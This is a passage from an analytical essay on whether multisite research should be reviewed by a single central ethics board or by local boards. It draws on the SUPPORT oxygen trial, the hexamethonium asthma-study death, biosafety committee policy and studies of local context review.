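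Giving a reason is not enough if the reason is bad. *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (Getz, 2011) describes how a dozen IRBs reviewed a general brochure about taking part in clinical trials. All suggested changes, but only one rejected it, because it considered the word "hope" coercive. Getz chairs the organisation that wrote the brochure, so he is not a neutral witness. Ho's parity test is still useful here, because it would require the board to say whether it also objects to the word in the hospital's own leaflets about treatment and, if not, why not.

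### Reasonable disagreement about risk

Two committees can agree on all the facts and still reach different decisions. Suppose both accept that an extra biopsy will seriously injure about one participant in 1,000, and that the results may improve treatment for many later patients. One committee thinks the risk is worth taking and the other does not, and no further measurement would settle the disagreement. Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin argued in 2004 that committees can reasonably weigh risks and benefits differently. If they are right, opposite decisions do not prove that either committee made a mistake.

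Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, present the problem as a dilemma. Boards can follow something like an algorithm, which guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, or they can use discretion to consider those factors and reach inconsistent decisions. Friesen and colleagues compare this to criminal sentencing, where a fixed tariff gives everyone convicted of the same offence the same sentence, whatever the circumstances. A judge with discretion can take these into account, but another judge might have passed a different sentence. They prefer discretion for boards, with safeguards to improve consistency.

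This is a good argument against replacing boards with a checklist, but a weaker defence of opposite verdicts on an identical protocol. Discretion is valuable because two studies that look the same under a rule may differ in ways the rule ignores. When two boards read the same protocol for similar sites, there is no such difference for them to consider. Their disagreement is then a drawback of discretion, though perhaps one worth accepting. Trace and Kolstoe similarly accept that nobody can reduce ethics review to an algorithm, but deny that this gives committees permission to be inconsistent.

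A board's task also leaves less room for disagreement than the biopsy example suggests. Rosenfeld describes a board's first job as deciding whether the balance of risk and benefit is good enough to offer people the choice of taking part. A board member who would decline the biopsy could still think that a well-informed adult should be free to accept it. If several competent boards would approve a study, that is some evidence that it passes this test. This reasoning is much weaker for babies and unconscious patients, who cannot make the choice themselves.

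In the Harvard Medical School essay, Griffen Allen makes a more ambitious defence of disagreement. He argues that if disagreement within a board is valuable, disagreement between boards can be equally valuable. But members of one board hear each other's objections before they decide, while separate boards usually don't learn what the others thought. Allen more or less concedes this when he says the problem is that boards seldom publish or discuss their reasons. He suggests that boards should routinely review one another's decisions and open them to public comment. He also accepts that some variation is plainly bad, such as a board that consistently underestimates risk.

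It is often impossible to check from current records whether two decisions differed for a good reason. Federal rules require minutes to give the basis for disapproving a study or requiring changes, and to summarise disputed issues. Rosenfeld says that worries about privacy and liability have encouraged boards to record little more than that. Minutes may therefore include almost none of the reasoning behind an undisputed approval, and boards approve most of what they review.

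### Each board's own precedents

Studies of variation between boards tend to attribute it to uneven resources, on the theory that boards with more staff, time and training would agree more. Laura Stark, a Vanderbilt University researcher, adds another cause in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*. She found that members rarely reasoned from broad rules such as the Common Rule and instead compared the protocol with earlier ones their board had decided. Stark calls these earlier cases local precedents, and every board has different ones.

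Precedents complicate the complaint about like cases, because a board that follows its own precedents is treating like cases alike. One board might approve a survey of teenagers without requiring parental permission and hear nothing more about it, while another approves a similar survey and receives angry calls from parents. If both boards review the same new protocol years later, the first may approve it and the second may require parental permission. Both would be consistent with their own past decisions, and they will go on disagreeing for as long as they remain so.

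This explains the difference without justifying it. If the angry calls revealed a real problem with such surveys, the first board ought to know about them. If they came from two unusual families, the second board should probably stop relying on them. Courts that follow precedent publish their decisions, and higher courts settle conflicts between them. IRBs generally have no published decisions and no higher body to settle conflicts, although the national board that Katz and colleagues proposed in the 1970s would have provided both.

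Stark sees nothing inherently wrong with precedents, but she points out that boards now depend on members' memories. A board whose members serve for years can become rigid and look for an ever narrower range of problems, while one whose members leave quickly may contradict its earlier decisions. One of her remedies is a searchable collection of past decisions. Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, built one for internal use, and the University of Otago in New Zealand houses a public archive. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* reports a pilot of a tool for summarising decisions so that other boards could use them. The work proved harder than expected, and no such system has come into wide use. Sharing decisions could also lead boards to copy each other's mistakes.

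### Agreement on a wrong answer

Researchers who study measurement distinguish reliability from validity. Thermometers are reliable if they all give the same reading in the same room, and valid if that reading is the actual temperature. Thermometers that all read two degrees low are reliable but not valid. Similarly, committees are reliable if they reach the same verdict on the same protocol, and valid if the verdict is right.

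When committees disagree, they can't all be right, at least if the question has a right answer. Nine committees approved the English neonatal trial and three refused it, so either three or nine of them were wrong. Had all 12 agreed, they could still all have been wrong. Rosenfeld makes the same point when he says that inappropriately consistent decisions are as troubling as arbitrarily inconsistent ones.

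The SUPPORT trial shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. It enrolled about 1,300 extremely premature babies at US hospitals between 2005 and 2009. These babies often need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes, and too little can damage the brain or kill them. Doctors commonly aimed for a blood oxygen saturation between 85% and 95%. The trial randomly assigned each baby to the lower part of that range (85–89%) or the upper part (91–95%). Boards at more than twenty hospitals approved it. The results, published in 2010, showed that about 20% of the babies in the lower group died before leaving hospital, compared with about 16% in the upper group. Among the survivors, severe eye disease was about half as common in the lower group.

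In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees IRBs, wrote to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the trial's lead site. It had found that the trial's consent forms did not adequately describe to parents the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death. The Birmingham form mentioned that the lower range might reduce severe eye disease, but not that it might increase the risk of death. It also stated that, because all the treatments were standard care, the study involved no predictable increase in risk.

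The trial's defenders included the leaders of NIH, which had funded it, and a large group of bioethicists. They argued that every baby received oxygen within the range doctors already used, and that earlier evidence had not shown more deaths at the lower end. Babies in both groups also survived at a higher rate than eligible babies outside the trial, though the babies outside it may have been sicker to begin with. In their view, OHRP was judging the forms with knowledge that only the trial had produced.

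OHRP's supporters, who also included many bioethicists, replied that the investigators were counting deaths because they thought the death rate might differ between the two ranges. Random assignment also changed the care of many babies, whose doctors might otherwise have aimed for the middle of the range or adjusted the target for each child. In June 2013 OHRP suspended its enforcement action while it worked on new guidance, but did not withdraw its criticism.

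The criticism of the consent form seems right, even if the defenders are right that the trial was worth doing. The form could have told parents that nobody knew which range was safer, and that death was one of the outcomes the trial would compare. If the criticism is right, more than twenty boards approved the study without making sure the form plainly stated its most serious risk. But if the defenders are also right about the form, the local boards were correct and the central body was mistaken. The number of boards that approved the study can't settle which side is right, partly because they had all read the same investigators' account of the risks.

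### Whether many reviewers catch more

Separate reviews are attractive because one board may catch a flaw that another misses. Suppose five hospitals plan to run a protocol with a dangerous flaw, and each hospital's board has a 50% chance of spotting it. If the boards work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, compared with 50% for a single board.

But a correction made at one hospital protects only that hospital's patients. If each board that spots the flaw fixes it without telling the others, then on average half of the hospitals still run the flawed version, the same exposure as under the single board. The five boards spread the risk more evenly, whereas the single board protects everyone or no one. The average falls only if the boards share what they find.

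Reviewers may also relax when they know that others are looking. If each board's chance of spotting the flaw drops from 50% to 20%, the chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Both the 50% and the 20% are illustrative. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the hospitals enrol equal numbers of patients.

| Arrangement | Chance that no board spots the flaw | Average share of patients exposed |
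|---|---|---|
| One board for all five hospitals, spots it 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Five boards at 50% each, findings kept local | 3% | 50% |
| Five boards at 50% each, findings shared | 3% | 3% |
| Five relaxed boards at 20% each, findings kept local | 33% | 80% |
| Five relaxed boards at 20% each, findings shared | 33% | 33% |

Jerry Menikoff, then the director of OHRP, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that the old system kept findings local. As Getz recounts it, Menikoff thought that duplicate reviews brought few benefits and might even weaken protection, because an individual board felt powerless to change a shared protocol. If a board had serious concerns about the design, its hospital usually left the study or the sponsor dropped the hospital, and the protocol went ahead unchanged elsewhere. When twenty boards review a protocol, responsibility is diffused,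 because none of them has the authority to fix it for everyone and so none is clearly answerable if it stays as it is. A single board can insist on a change at every site, and is responsible if it fails to do so.

Menikoff's argument is strongest when a study can easily replace a hospital that leaves. Investigators who need a particular hospital's patients have more reason to change the protocol for everyone. The argument also supports the less drastic reform of requiring the research team to send every board's serious objections to all the others. That would keep the extra readers and make their findings more useful, though the boards would still have to agree on how to respond.

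Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of extra readers even when the boards communicate perfectly. Suppose no board would recognise 30% of dangerous flaws, perhaps because all the members had similar training or the protocol describes the danger as routine. If each board spots about 71% of the rest, its overall success rate is still 50%, but the chance that all five miss a flaw is about 30%, ten times higher than if their mistakes were independent. If OHRP was right about SUPPORT, the missing warning about death looks like a flaw of this kind, and a twenty-first board with similar members would probably have missed it too.

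More boards also mean more chances to make a study worse. If each of five boards has a 10% chance of demanding a harmful change, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so. In the research team's view, some sites in the VA study asked for such changes. Much of the extra effort goes into wording. Robertson cites a 52-site drug trial whose team spent more than $100,000 in staff time, mainly on exchanges with local boards that wanted their own standard text in the consent forms.

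On the table's figures, a single board would need to spot about 67% of dangerous flaws to match five relaxed boards that shared their findings, and 97% to match five attentive ones that did the same. But it would need to spot only a little over half to do better than five attentive boards that kept their findings to themselves.

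## Whether a shared committee has more expertise

Supporters of central review expect a single board to catch more problems than a local one, mainly because it can gather more expertise. Expertise here includes at least three abilities. Scientific expertise helps a reviewer see that a drug may damage the lungs. Regulatory expertise helps a reviewer notice that a study needs a federal permit, or that its consent form leaves out something the law requires. Expertise in judging risk helps a reviewer estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and decide whether the benefits justify it.

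A professor of lung medicine may never have read the Common Rule, and an administrator who knows the regulations well may not recognise a toxic drug. A shared committee should help with both problems by bringing together specialists who have the relevant knowledge. It is less clear that anyone has expertise in judging risk, since that would mean judging it measurably better than other people.

### What US rules require of members

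The Common Rule requires an IRB to be "sufficiently qualified" through its members' experience and expertise. The full passage, quoted in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, also calls for members who know the relevant law, the institution's commitments and the standards of professional conduct. A board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable groups, such as children or prisoners, must consider including someone who has worked with them. But the rule doesn't specify any scientific specialties, so a board whose only scientist is a psychologist could lawfully review a drug trial if it considered itself qualified. Rosenfeld describes a continuing debate about whether boards need members who know the science of every protocol. He argues that the members and any consultants must at least understand enough between them to judge whether the risks are reasonable and as low as possible.

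The rules for biosafety committees are more specific. Under the draft policy that NIH published in August, an institution that works at the two highest containment levels would need a biosafety officer as a voting member of its IBC. One that keeps large animals for such research would need an expert in animal containment. Research on gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a population, would require someone who can assess ecological risk, though that person could be a consultant. Even the current rules don't require the consultant to be local, according to UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a summary by a Maryland university.

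A small hospital's board can consult a toxicologist too, which weakens the case for a central board. However, an IRB calls in consultants at its own discretion, so its members have to recognize when they need one, and they may not if they know nothing about a drug's history.

### Why pooling should help

Suppose one protocol in 500 involves giving people an old drug by a new route. The teaching hospital whose IRB reviewed 168 new protocols in a year would see such a study about once every three years, and could hardly justify keeping a specialist on the board for it. A board that served fifty hospitals of that size would see about 17 a year and could recruit a specialist. Its other members would also learn from the protocols. After reading a dozen for similar drugs, they would know which side effects earlier investigators had worried about and could ask why the latest investigator did not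 mention them. The National Cancer Institute's central board, which reviews cancer trials for many hospitals, has this advantage.

Experience improves judgment mainly when people find out whether they were right. A central board has some advantage in this too, because it can receive reports of unexpected harm from every site and may notice a pattern that no single hospital would see. But it never learns what would have happened in the studies it refused, and a study that harmed nobody may still have been unsafe.

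All this is plausible, but it is not evidence that central boards make better decisions. Researchers can count the specialists on a board, but without an accepted measure of review quality, they cannot easily show that those specialists improved its decisions.

### The hexamethonium study

The best-known case of missing expertise is the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. To study how deep breaths relax the airways, the researchers asked volunteers to inhale hexamethonium, a drug once used to treat high blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved it for inhalation. Roche was the third person to receive it in the study. The board at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had approved the protocol.

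OHRP visited Hopkins that July. OHRP (2001) found that neither the investigators nor the board had obtained published work linking hexamethonium to lung damage. It called this work "readily available" through routine database searches and recent textbooks. The lead investigator, Alkis Togias, had searched the literature and cited four reports in which 20 patients inhaled the drug without apparent harm, but he had missed 1950s reports of toxicity. The board did not ask for animal data on the inhaled drug and did not know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only. Hopkins later explained that the board had relied on an investigator it knew to be experienced.

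A pharmacologist might well have found the missing papers, but some of the board's members knew enough to ask about the drug. FDA (2001) notes in its inspection record that two members had asked in writing about the drug's status with the regulator. One had asked how old the chemical was and how anyone would check its potency. Another had asked what the usual dose was and why the protocol used the dose it did. The inspectors found no document showing that anyone had sent these questions to the investigator. The board approved its protocols in a single block vote at the end of each meeting, and OHRP found that most new protocols at Hopkins were never discussed at a meeting.

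So some members knew enough to be suspicious, but under the board's procedures their knowledge went unused. Moving the protocol to a more expert board with the same procedures might have changed nothing. OHRP was also concerned that chairs and members did not know the federal rules in detail, and that the medical school's two boards had too much work. It thought the school needed more boards. A central board that took over fifty hospitals' protocols without hiring enough reviewers could also end up approving studies in blocks.

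According to *Hospital halts research after volunteer's death*, Hopkins' own committee of inquiry reached a narrower conclusion, that the board should have asked Togias to get the FDA's opinion on the drug. A national body with its own toxicologists would then have answered one difficult question, and the hospital would have done the rest of the review. An IRB specialist quoted in *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* thought that boards should independently review the safety of what researchers propose to give people, and said that he searched the medical databases himself. Neither remedy requires a central board, and today's single-IRB rule would probably not have moved the review to one anyway, since the study seems to have run only at Hopkins.

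Even a very good search would have missed some of the danger. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes* describes an earlier experiment at the University of California, San Francisco, in which two volunteers became ill, one seriously, after inhaling hexamethonium. The researchers did not report the illnesses, and Togias cited their study as his main evidence that large inhaled doses were safe. *Second US institute investigates use of drug in asthma trial* (Josefson, 2001) reported that the university began re-examining the data only after Roche's death. A committee of leading lung specialists would have read the same incomplete paper, although one of them might have heard about the illnesses from a colleague.

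### National committees for gene therapy

Some countries pool expertise for one difficult field and leave other research to ordinary committees. UK regulations of 2004 made the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee the national ethics committee for gene therapy trials. The UK's ethics service also directs some other kinds of research, such as studies of adults who cannot consent, to committees with suitable experience or training. These applicants get a specialised committee even though no single board reviews all research.

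The United States has moved the other way. NIH set up a national committee on recombinant DNA in 1974, and in 1976 that committee's guidelines required institutions to establish IBCs, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The national committee later reviewed gene therapy trials too. NIH (2018) proposed ending that review, partly to avoid duplicating the FDA's, and refocusing the guidelines on laboratory safety. The change left more to the local committees. In a follow-up notice, NIH reported that most commenters from the biosafety profession wanted IBCs to keep reviewing gene therapy, but that many comments raised concerns about what exactly their role should be.

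Nobody seems to have compared how well the two countries' committees review these trials. The argument for a national committee is probably strongest while a technology is new and few people understand it, and weaker once most large hospitals employ somebody who does. But experts in a new field are also the most likely to have trained together, to work on the same approach and to want it to succeed. A national committee drawn from such a field can adopt one school's view of which risks are serious. A local committee can do the same, but it cannot impose that view on the whole country.

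### Whether experts agree about biological risk

Pooling risk experts would be more attractive if they tended to agree. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students to assess four real student projects for "dual use" risk, the danger that somebody could misuse the results of legitimate research. One project used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and another engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. Each participant read a few pages about a project, answered questions adapted from federal guidance and rated the risk from 1 to 5. They also said which of eight precautions the team should take, from extra training to stopping the project.

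For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Greene and colleagues expected experts to vary less than students because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no evidence that they did. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research with dual use potential ranged from 3% to 100%.

Two experts picked at random agreed on about 60% of the precautions for a project, little more than they would by chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or about 30%, and two people who each endorsed 30% at random would agree about 58% of the time. This gives a kappa of only about 0.05, though the calculation is rough because it treats all eight precautions alike.

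Reviewers probably disagree less in real reviews than they did in the study, because Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects and the reviewers worked alone and could not question the researchers. With 8 to 11 experts per project, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between experts and students. The experts may also have noticed better reasons for concern than the students did, even if their ratings varied as much. Still, the results give little reason to think that a panel of experienced reviewers would come to agree on one standard of acceptable risk.

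They also bear on how large a shared committee should be. One of the eight experts who assessed the psilocybin project wanted to stop it. If one in eight experts generally would want to, a random panel of five has a 51% chance of including none of them, Greene and colleagues calculate. Five was the minimum size for institutional dual use panels under the federal policy they studied, which a new policy replaced in July 2026, according to University of Michigan's *IBC Policies & Guidelines*. By the same arithmetic, the chance falls to 13% for a panel of 15. A central body can recruit 15 members more easily than a small college can. But if it has only five, a view held by an eighth of experts may be missing from the review of every project in the country.

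A larger panel helps only if members who disagree say so and the others listen. Rosenfeld notes that a few members often dominate board discussions through their authority, expertise or personality. An eminent specialist can be hard to contradict, so there is a reason to collect members' views in writing before they meet, and Greene and colleagues recommend something similar.

### Sharing expertise between biosafety committees

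Greene and colleagues studied individuals. Plous and Herzog sent the same protocol to several animal committees, but nobody seems to have done this with IBCs. The evidence that IBCs differ in expertise is mostly testimony. According to NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), participants at a meeting for staff from institutions with small research programmes said that small institutions often have trouble staffing an IBC appropriately. Others warned that smaller institutions would find it harder to cope if NIH widened the committees' remit, as it now proposes. These are comments from individuals, not a survey, but a small college probably can't find the same range of specialists as a large medical school.

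One solution is to send each protocol to the committee that knows most about it. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) describes an agreement among 16 institutions in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, that lets one institutional biosafety committee review a project for the others. If a scientist at one hospital needs to use a neighbour's high-containment laboratory, the neighbour's committee can do the review because it already knows how to assess such work. The scientist's own hospital still trains its staff and provides their occupational health care, and each institution inspects its own facilities.

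Caruso and colleagues report that the committees' staff came to trust and learn from one another, and that there were fewer duplicate reviews. They give no data on whether reviews improved or laboratories became safer. Fewer studies used the agreement in its first year than they had expected. The agreement is hard to extend beyond the area because NIH requires two members who represent the surrounding community. Caruso and colleagues suggest letting these members represent communities more broadly, or having a local person join the review by video.

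NIH's draft policy divides the work between NIH and local committees according to whether a question is new. If a biological agent is new and has no recommended containment level, NIH would set the level itself. NIH would also review the first requests to lower containment for the most dangerous agents and publish its approvals, after which local committees could approve the same arrangement themselves. In June, NIH had listed this approach as one option and approving every such request itself as another. The draft's division seems sensible because it uses scarce expertise on questions nobody has answered before. Local committees could still demand stricter precautions based on what they know about their buildings and staff.

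The draft also proposes a national centre to collect and analyse reports of accidents and near misses, with the institutions' names removed. This would let a small committee learn from other laboratories' mistakes without giving up its own review. But institutions would choose whether to report near misses, so most of these reports might come from those that are already careful.

NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records a suggestion from some microbiologists to give institutions' own biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH approval for certain experiments.

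### Expertise that has to stay at the site

Reviewing protocols also trains the reviewers. A doctor who spends three years on a hospital's board learns what usually goes wrong in trials and may recognise it later on the ward. If the hospital sends all its reviews elsewhere, it gradually loses people with this training, even though only its staff can see a participant become ill.

Hu, Holl and Raval (2022), in *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*, worry that only a few children's hospitals will have the resources to take part in single-IRB review. When they launched a trial at 18 children's hospitals, none was willing to act as the single IRB, so the team hired a commercial board. That board may have been competent, but the hospitals presumably had plenty of paediatric expertise, and many of them insisted on reviewing the protocol in parallel. A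 system that assigns the review to any board willing to do it may not choose the most expert board.

The hexamethonium study shows how much depends on people at the site. The first volunteer to inhale the drug had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. OHRP found that the investigators did not promptly report this and gave the drug to others before the symptoms had gone. A distant board could not have observed the symptoms itself, but the local board did not learn of them in time either, although it belonged to the hospital where the study took place.

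## What local knowledge adds to review

A shared board can hire more specialists than a hospital's own board, but most of its members do not work where the study will take place. When NIH required multisite studies to use a single IRB, it expected each site to send that board the information it needed about local context and state rules, but did not specify what that information was. Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024), in *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, call local context the most common concern about single-IRB review and try to find out what experts mean by it.

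### Five goals and four kinds of information

Morain and colleagues started from a scoping review, a survey of what people had already written on the subject. It found five possible goals for local context review:

- protecting the rights and welfare of local participants
- complying with the relevant laws and policies
- checking that the study is feasible at the site
- improving the quality of the research
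- promoting procedural justice, or fairness in how decisions are made

It also found four categories of information that a reviewer might consider: the characteristics of the participants and the population they come from, the investigator and research team, the institution, and state and local law.

The team then put these lists to a panel using a modified Delphi process, in which experts answer a survey, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again. The 21 panellists included heads of research oversight offices, investigators who had published on single IRBs, community representatives, and people from commercial and government boards. The team picked the university oversight experts from the 30 best-funded centres in a federal clinical research programme, so small hospitals probably had little say.

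In the first round, in late 2023, the panel rated the goals, the categories and 13 types of study that might deserve an exemption from single-IRB review. Twenty panellists rated them again in February 2024, and 18 commented on a draft report that spring. A goal reached the second round only if most of the panel agreed with it. A proposed exemption stayed in if most of the panel agreed or were unsure. Morain and colleagues give no threshold for consensus, so the vote counts are more useful than the label "consensus".

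The panel seems to have dropped only one goal, procedural justice, in the first round. In the second, 18 of 20 panellists agreed that local context review should protect participants, and 15 agreed that it should ensure compliance. Only 11 supported checking feasibility, and 10 supported improving research quality. Asked which goal mattered most, 10 chose compliance and nine chose protection. The priority affects what expertise a board needs most, because ensuring compliance takes a good lawyer in each state, while protecting participants takes somebody who knows the patients.

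Most of the panel thought reviewers should consider all four categories of information, but the panel could not agree on when local context matters enough to exempt a study from review by a single IRB. The only exemption to win a majority, with 12 votes, was for non-clinical studies in which the sites do different things, and these are hardly single studies. Eight panellists would have exempted studies of unique ethnic or religious groups, and seven would have exempted emergency research without consent, in which doctors enrol patients who are too ill to be asked. Each of the six exemptions in the second round had at least one panellist strongly in favour and at least one strongly against. The panel agreed that some exemptions should exist, and 11 of 18 panellists wanted them decided case by case.

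### The argument for keeping review local

The usual case for local review can be set out like this:

1. Sites differ in ways that affect a study's risks or the consent of its participants.
2. Members of a local board know about these differences.
3. A distant board cannot learn about them.
4. So review must be local.

For *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies*, Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues (2019) interviewed 103 people who worked for single IRBs, at 20 boards that included none of the four largest commercial ones. Many thought that others exaggerated the importance of local knowledge. One chair said that his board did not write different conditions for different hospitals. Another suspected that local boards were protecting their turf, and remarked that everybody now has the same Starbucks. These interviewees had as much reason to play down local differences as the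 local board members in Klitzman's earlier interviews had to play them up when they spoke of community values.

But when Klitzman and colleagues asked for examples, the same group gave some good ones. A payment of $100 means little in the San Francisco Bay Area, but in Mississippi it might tempt a poor person to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. In one drug study, participants had to eat a high-fat diet to help them absorb the drug, and the menu included no fish. Many participants in that area were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays. These examples show that sites sometimes differ, but the third premise is harder to defend.

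### State law on minors

State law is probably the easiest local fact for a distant board to learn. In most states people can consent to their own medical treatment at 18, but in a few the age is higher. An 18-year-old there may count as a child under the federal research rules, so the study would need a parent's permission and have to meet stricter limits on risk. Hu and colleagues add that state law can also affect who may consent for a child, when a minor counts as independent of their parents, and what a clinic must keep confidential about a teenager.

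A board in another state can look all this up, or ask. *Neurology research network starts IRB review* reports that when a central neurology board gets a paediatric protocol, it tells the sites to check their own state and local laws. Looking up the law for twenty states is slow, and applying it is harder than finding it. Fifteen of the 20 Delphi panellists agreed that a single IRB could not reasonably be expected to identify and interpret the law at every site. Some of them thought that each hospital's lawyers should do this instead of its IRB staff. If they are right, a hospital doesn't need its own board even to deal with state law, because its lawyers can do that.

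### A community that speaks another language

McKee (2022), in *Inclusion of Non-English-Speaking Participants in Studies of Parkinson's Disease*, points out that adding a language to a study can mean fundamental changes to the consent forms and the protocol, whereas no rule requires a different consent form for people of a different race or ethnicity. The team also has to decide which languages to include and justify the choice.

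One of the single IRBs that Klitzman and colleagues studied dealt with an area where many people spoke only Navajo. Translators are expensive, so a research team might leave these people out. A distant board can learn from census data that a county has many Navajo speakers, but it is less likely to know whether the hospital has an interpreter on the ward when patients enrol, or whether patients trust the interpreter. The chair of one commercial board, who had no obvious reason to favour local reviewers, thought that only local people could work out how to recruit a more diverse group.

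Local boards don't necessarily use this knowledge. Relias Media's *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes* describes a study of tuberculosis patients born abroad that needed consent documents in 10 languages and went to 36 boards. Local knowledge should have been useful in such a study, but a researcher on it, who sat on an IRB herself, said that most of the changes the boards requested had little to do with participants' safety and seemed meant to protect the institution.

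### A hospital with a poor record

If a trial requires a biopsy, and biopsies go wrong unusually often at one hospital, participants there face a higher risk. A board that knew this might exclude the hospital or insist on a more experienced surgeon.

A hospital could send its record of complications to a board anywhere, but small numbers are hard to interpret. If biopsies cause serious bleeding in 5% of patients at an average hospital, about a quarter of average hospitals will have had at least two cases in their last 20 biopsies by chance. A distant board would see only the number of cases, but a local surgeon may know whether they were bad luck or the result of a colleague's shaky technique.

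It may not see even those, because a hospital that wants to join a trial has little reason to volunteer information about its failures. Local members don't depend on the hospital to disclose them, but they may find it awkward to raise a colleague's failures in front of other colleagues. The second premise therefore needs to include the claim that local members know about the differences and are willing to act on them.

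### A children's hospital

An official at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, quoted by Klitzman and colleagues, complained in a comment on the proposed federal rule that his hospital received proposals for central review by boards with little or no visible experience of research on children. This is a serious objection to those boards, but it concerns expertise more than location, because using the board of another children's hospital, even a distant one, would resolve it.

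Hu and colleagues make a better case for local paediatric review. They note that a board with no experience of a procedure may judge it more cautiously. That caution is justified if the hospital's doctors have never performed the procedure on an infant either, because the risk there is probably higher, but not if they perform it every week and only the board is unfamiliar with it.

Under the federal rule, the single IRB decides the question for every site. A hospital that disagrees can still do its own review of the study and negotiate, but Hu and colleagues say there is no formal process for settling such disputes. If negotiation fails, the hospital can drop out, and the trial enrols a less representative group of children.

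### A tribal nation's own review

Some American Indian and Alaska Native tribes review research on their own people. Their local knowledge is one reason for them to do so, but their claim rests on their authority to govern themselves. A university board could study a tribe's history, language and health for years and still have no right to approve research on the tribe's behalf. The Common Rule reflects tribal authority by lifting its single-IRB requirement where the law, expressly including laws passed by a tribe's governing body, requires more than one review.

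*Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research*, which defends local committees, distinguishes two objections to having a single committee review research across borders. One is that the committee will not understand local values and priorities, and the other is that local committees lose the power to decide. Giving the single committee better information can address the first objection but not the second.

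American hospitals sometimes raise the second objection too. George Annas of Boston University, in another comment that Klitzman and colleagues quote, argued that IRBs exist because institutions are responsible for protecting their own communities, and that forcing institutions to outsource review undermines this responsibility. A hospital does owe its patients protection, but its claim to decide for them is much weaker than a tribe's because patients do not elect its board or make its rules.

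### What local boards actually change

If local knowledge regularly affects review, its effects should be visible in the protocols and consent forms that local boards approve. Ravina, Deuel and colleagues (2010), in *Local IRB Review of a Multicenter Trial*, looked for such effects in a placebo-controlled trial of coenzyme Q10 and vitamin E for Parkinson's disease. They compared the protocol and consent form that the coordinating centre had written, and its own IRB had approved, with the versions that the sites' boards approved. Five of the sites they studied used central IRBs, and the rest used their own.

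The boards made no substantive change to the protocol, but they did change the consent form. Of those changes, 76% inserted the institution's standard language. The average was 5.2 changes per site, according to slides by Check (2021) in *Literature Review*, so little more than one change per site was specific to the trial. Most of these apparently concerned how many people the trial expected to recruit. The revised forms were longer and harder to read than the original.

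The reviews took 61 days on average and cost $107,544. The trial appears to be the 52-site one that Robertson cites, although he describes the cost as staff time. *Can multiple IRBs spoil the broth?* (Goldman, 2010), an editorial published with the paper, breaks the cost down into $82,610 in fees and $24,934 in labour. Goldman accepts that local boards should check investigators' qualifications and make sure that recruitment is not coercive, but he complains that they spend too little time on these jobs because they are busy repeating the general review. He thinks a central board would free them to do the local part properly.

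Ravina and colleagues provide good evidence about documents but weaker evidence about how well review protects participants. Comparing documents would not reveal that a chair told an inexperienced investigator to get help, or that a board decided to check on a site every three months. The trial also tested two dietary supplements, so the boards had fewer dangers to find than they would have had with a new surgical technique.

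Other studies suggest the same, with exceptions. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes an Irish study of ageing in people with intellectual disabilities. For its fourth round of data collection, the team applied to 48 committees, most of them run by the organisations that supported the participants. Reviewers at these organisations were probably as well placed as any to know the participants. Six committees took between 21 and 47 weeks, and none of the 48 required a change to the protocol. But there may have been little left to find, because most of the organisations had approved earlier rounds, a university committee had already approved this one, and people with intellectual disabilities had helped to test the materials.

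Local boards sometimes ask for more than changes in wording. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols through 35 reviews, and four boards sought amendments to the protocol itself. Such requests do not necessarily reflect local knowledge, since a careful reader in another city might have made them too. The boards at the two coordinating sites asked for 19 and 15 changes, while no later board asked for more than 10. One would expect this if most of the faults were in the shared text and the first board to read it found many of them.

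The evidence on readability is mixed. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (2013) suggests, as Ravina and colleagues do, that consent forms get longer and harder to read as they pass through local boards. But *The impact of central IRB's on informed consent readability and trial adherence* found that in SPRINT, a large US blood pressure trial, forms from central boards read at about grade 13.4 and those from local boards at grade 12.3, both far too hard for many patients.

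### Knowledge that a site can send

A distant board can use local knowledge if someone at the site can write it down, knows that the board needs it and is willing to send it. The age of consent and the list of drugs that the hospital pharmacy stocks easily meet these conditions. Klitzman and colleagues mention one chair, a pharmacist, who always wondered whether a study's planners had checked the pharmacy's list.

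The Delphi panel also rated how well current processes let reviewers consider each category of information.

| Category | Example | Panellists who thought current processes adequate |
|---|---|---|
| State and local law | The age at which a patient can consent | 16 of 20 |
| Institution | Which drugs the pharmacy stocks | 14 of 20 |
| Investigator and team | Whether the investigator follows the rules | 12 of 20 |
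| Participants and population | Which languages patients speak | 9 of 20 |

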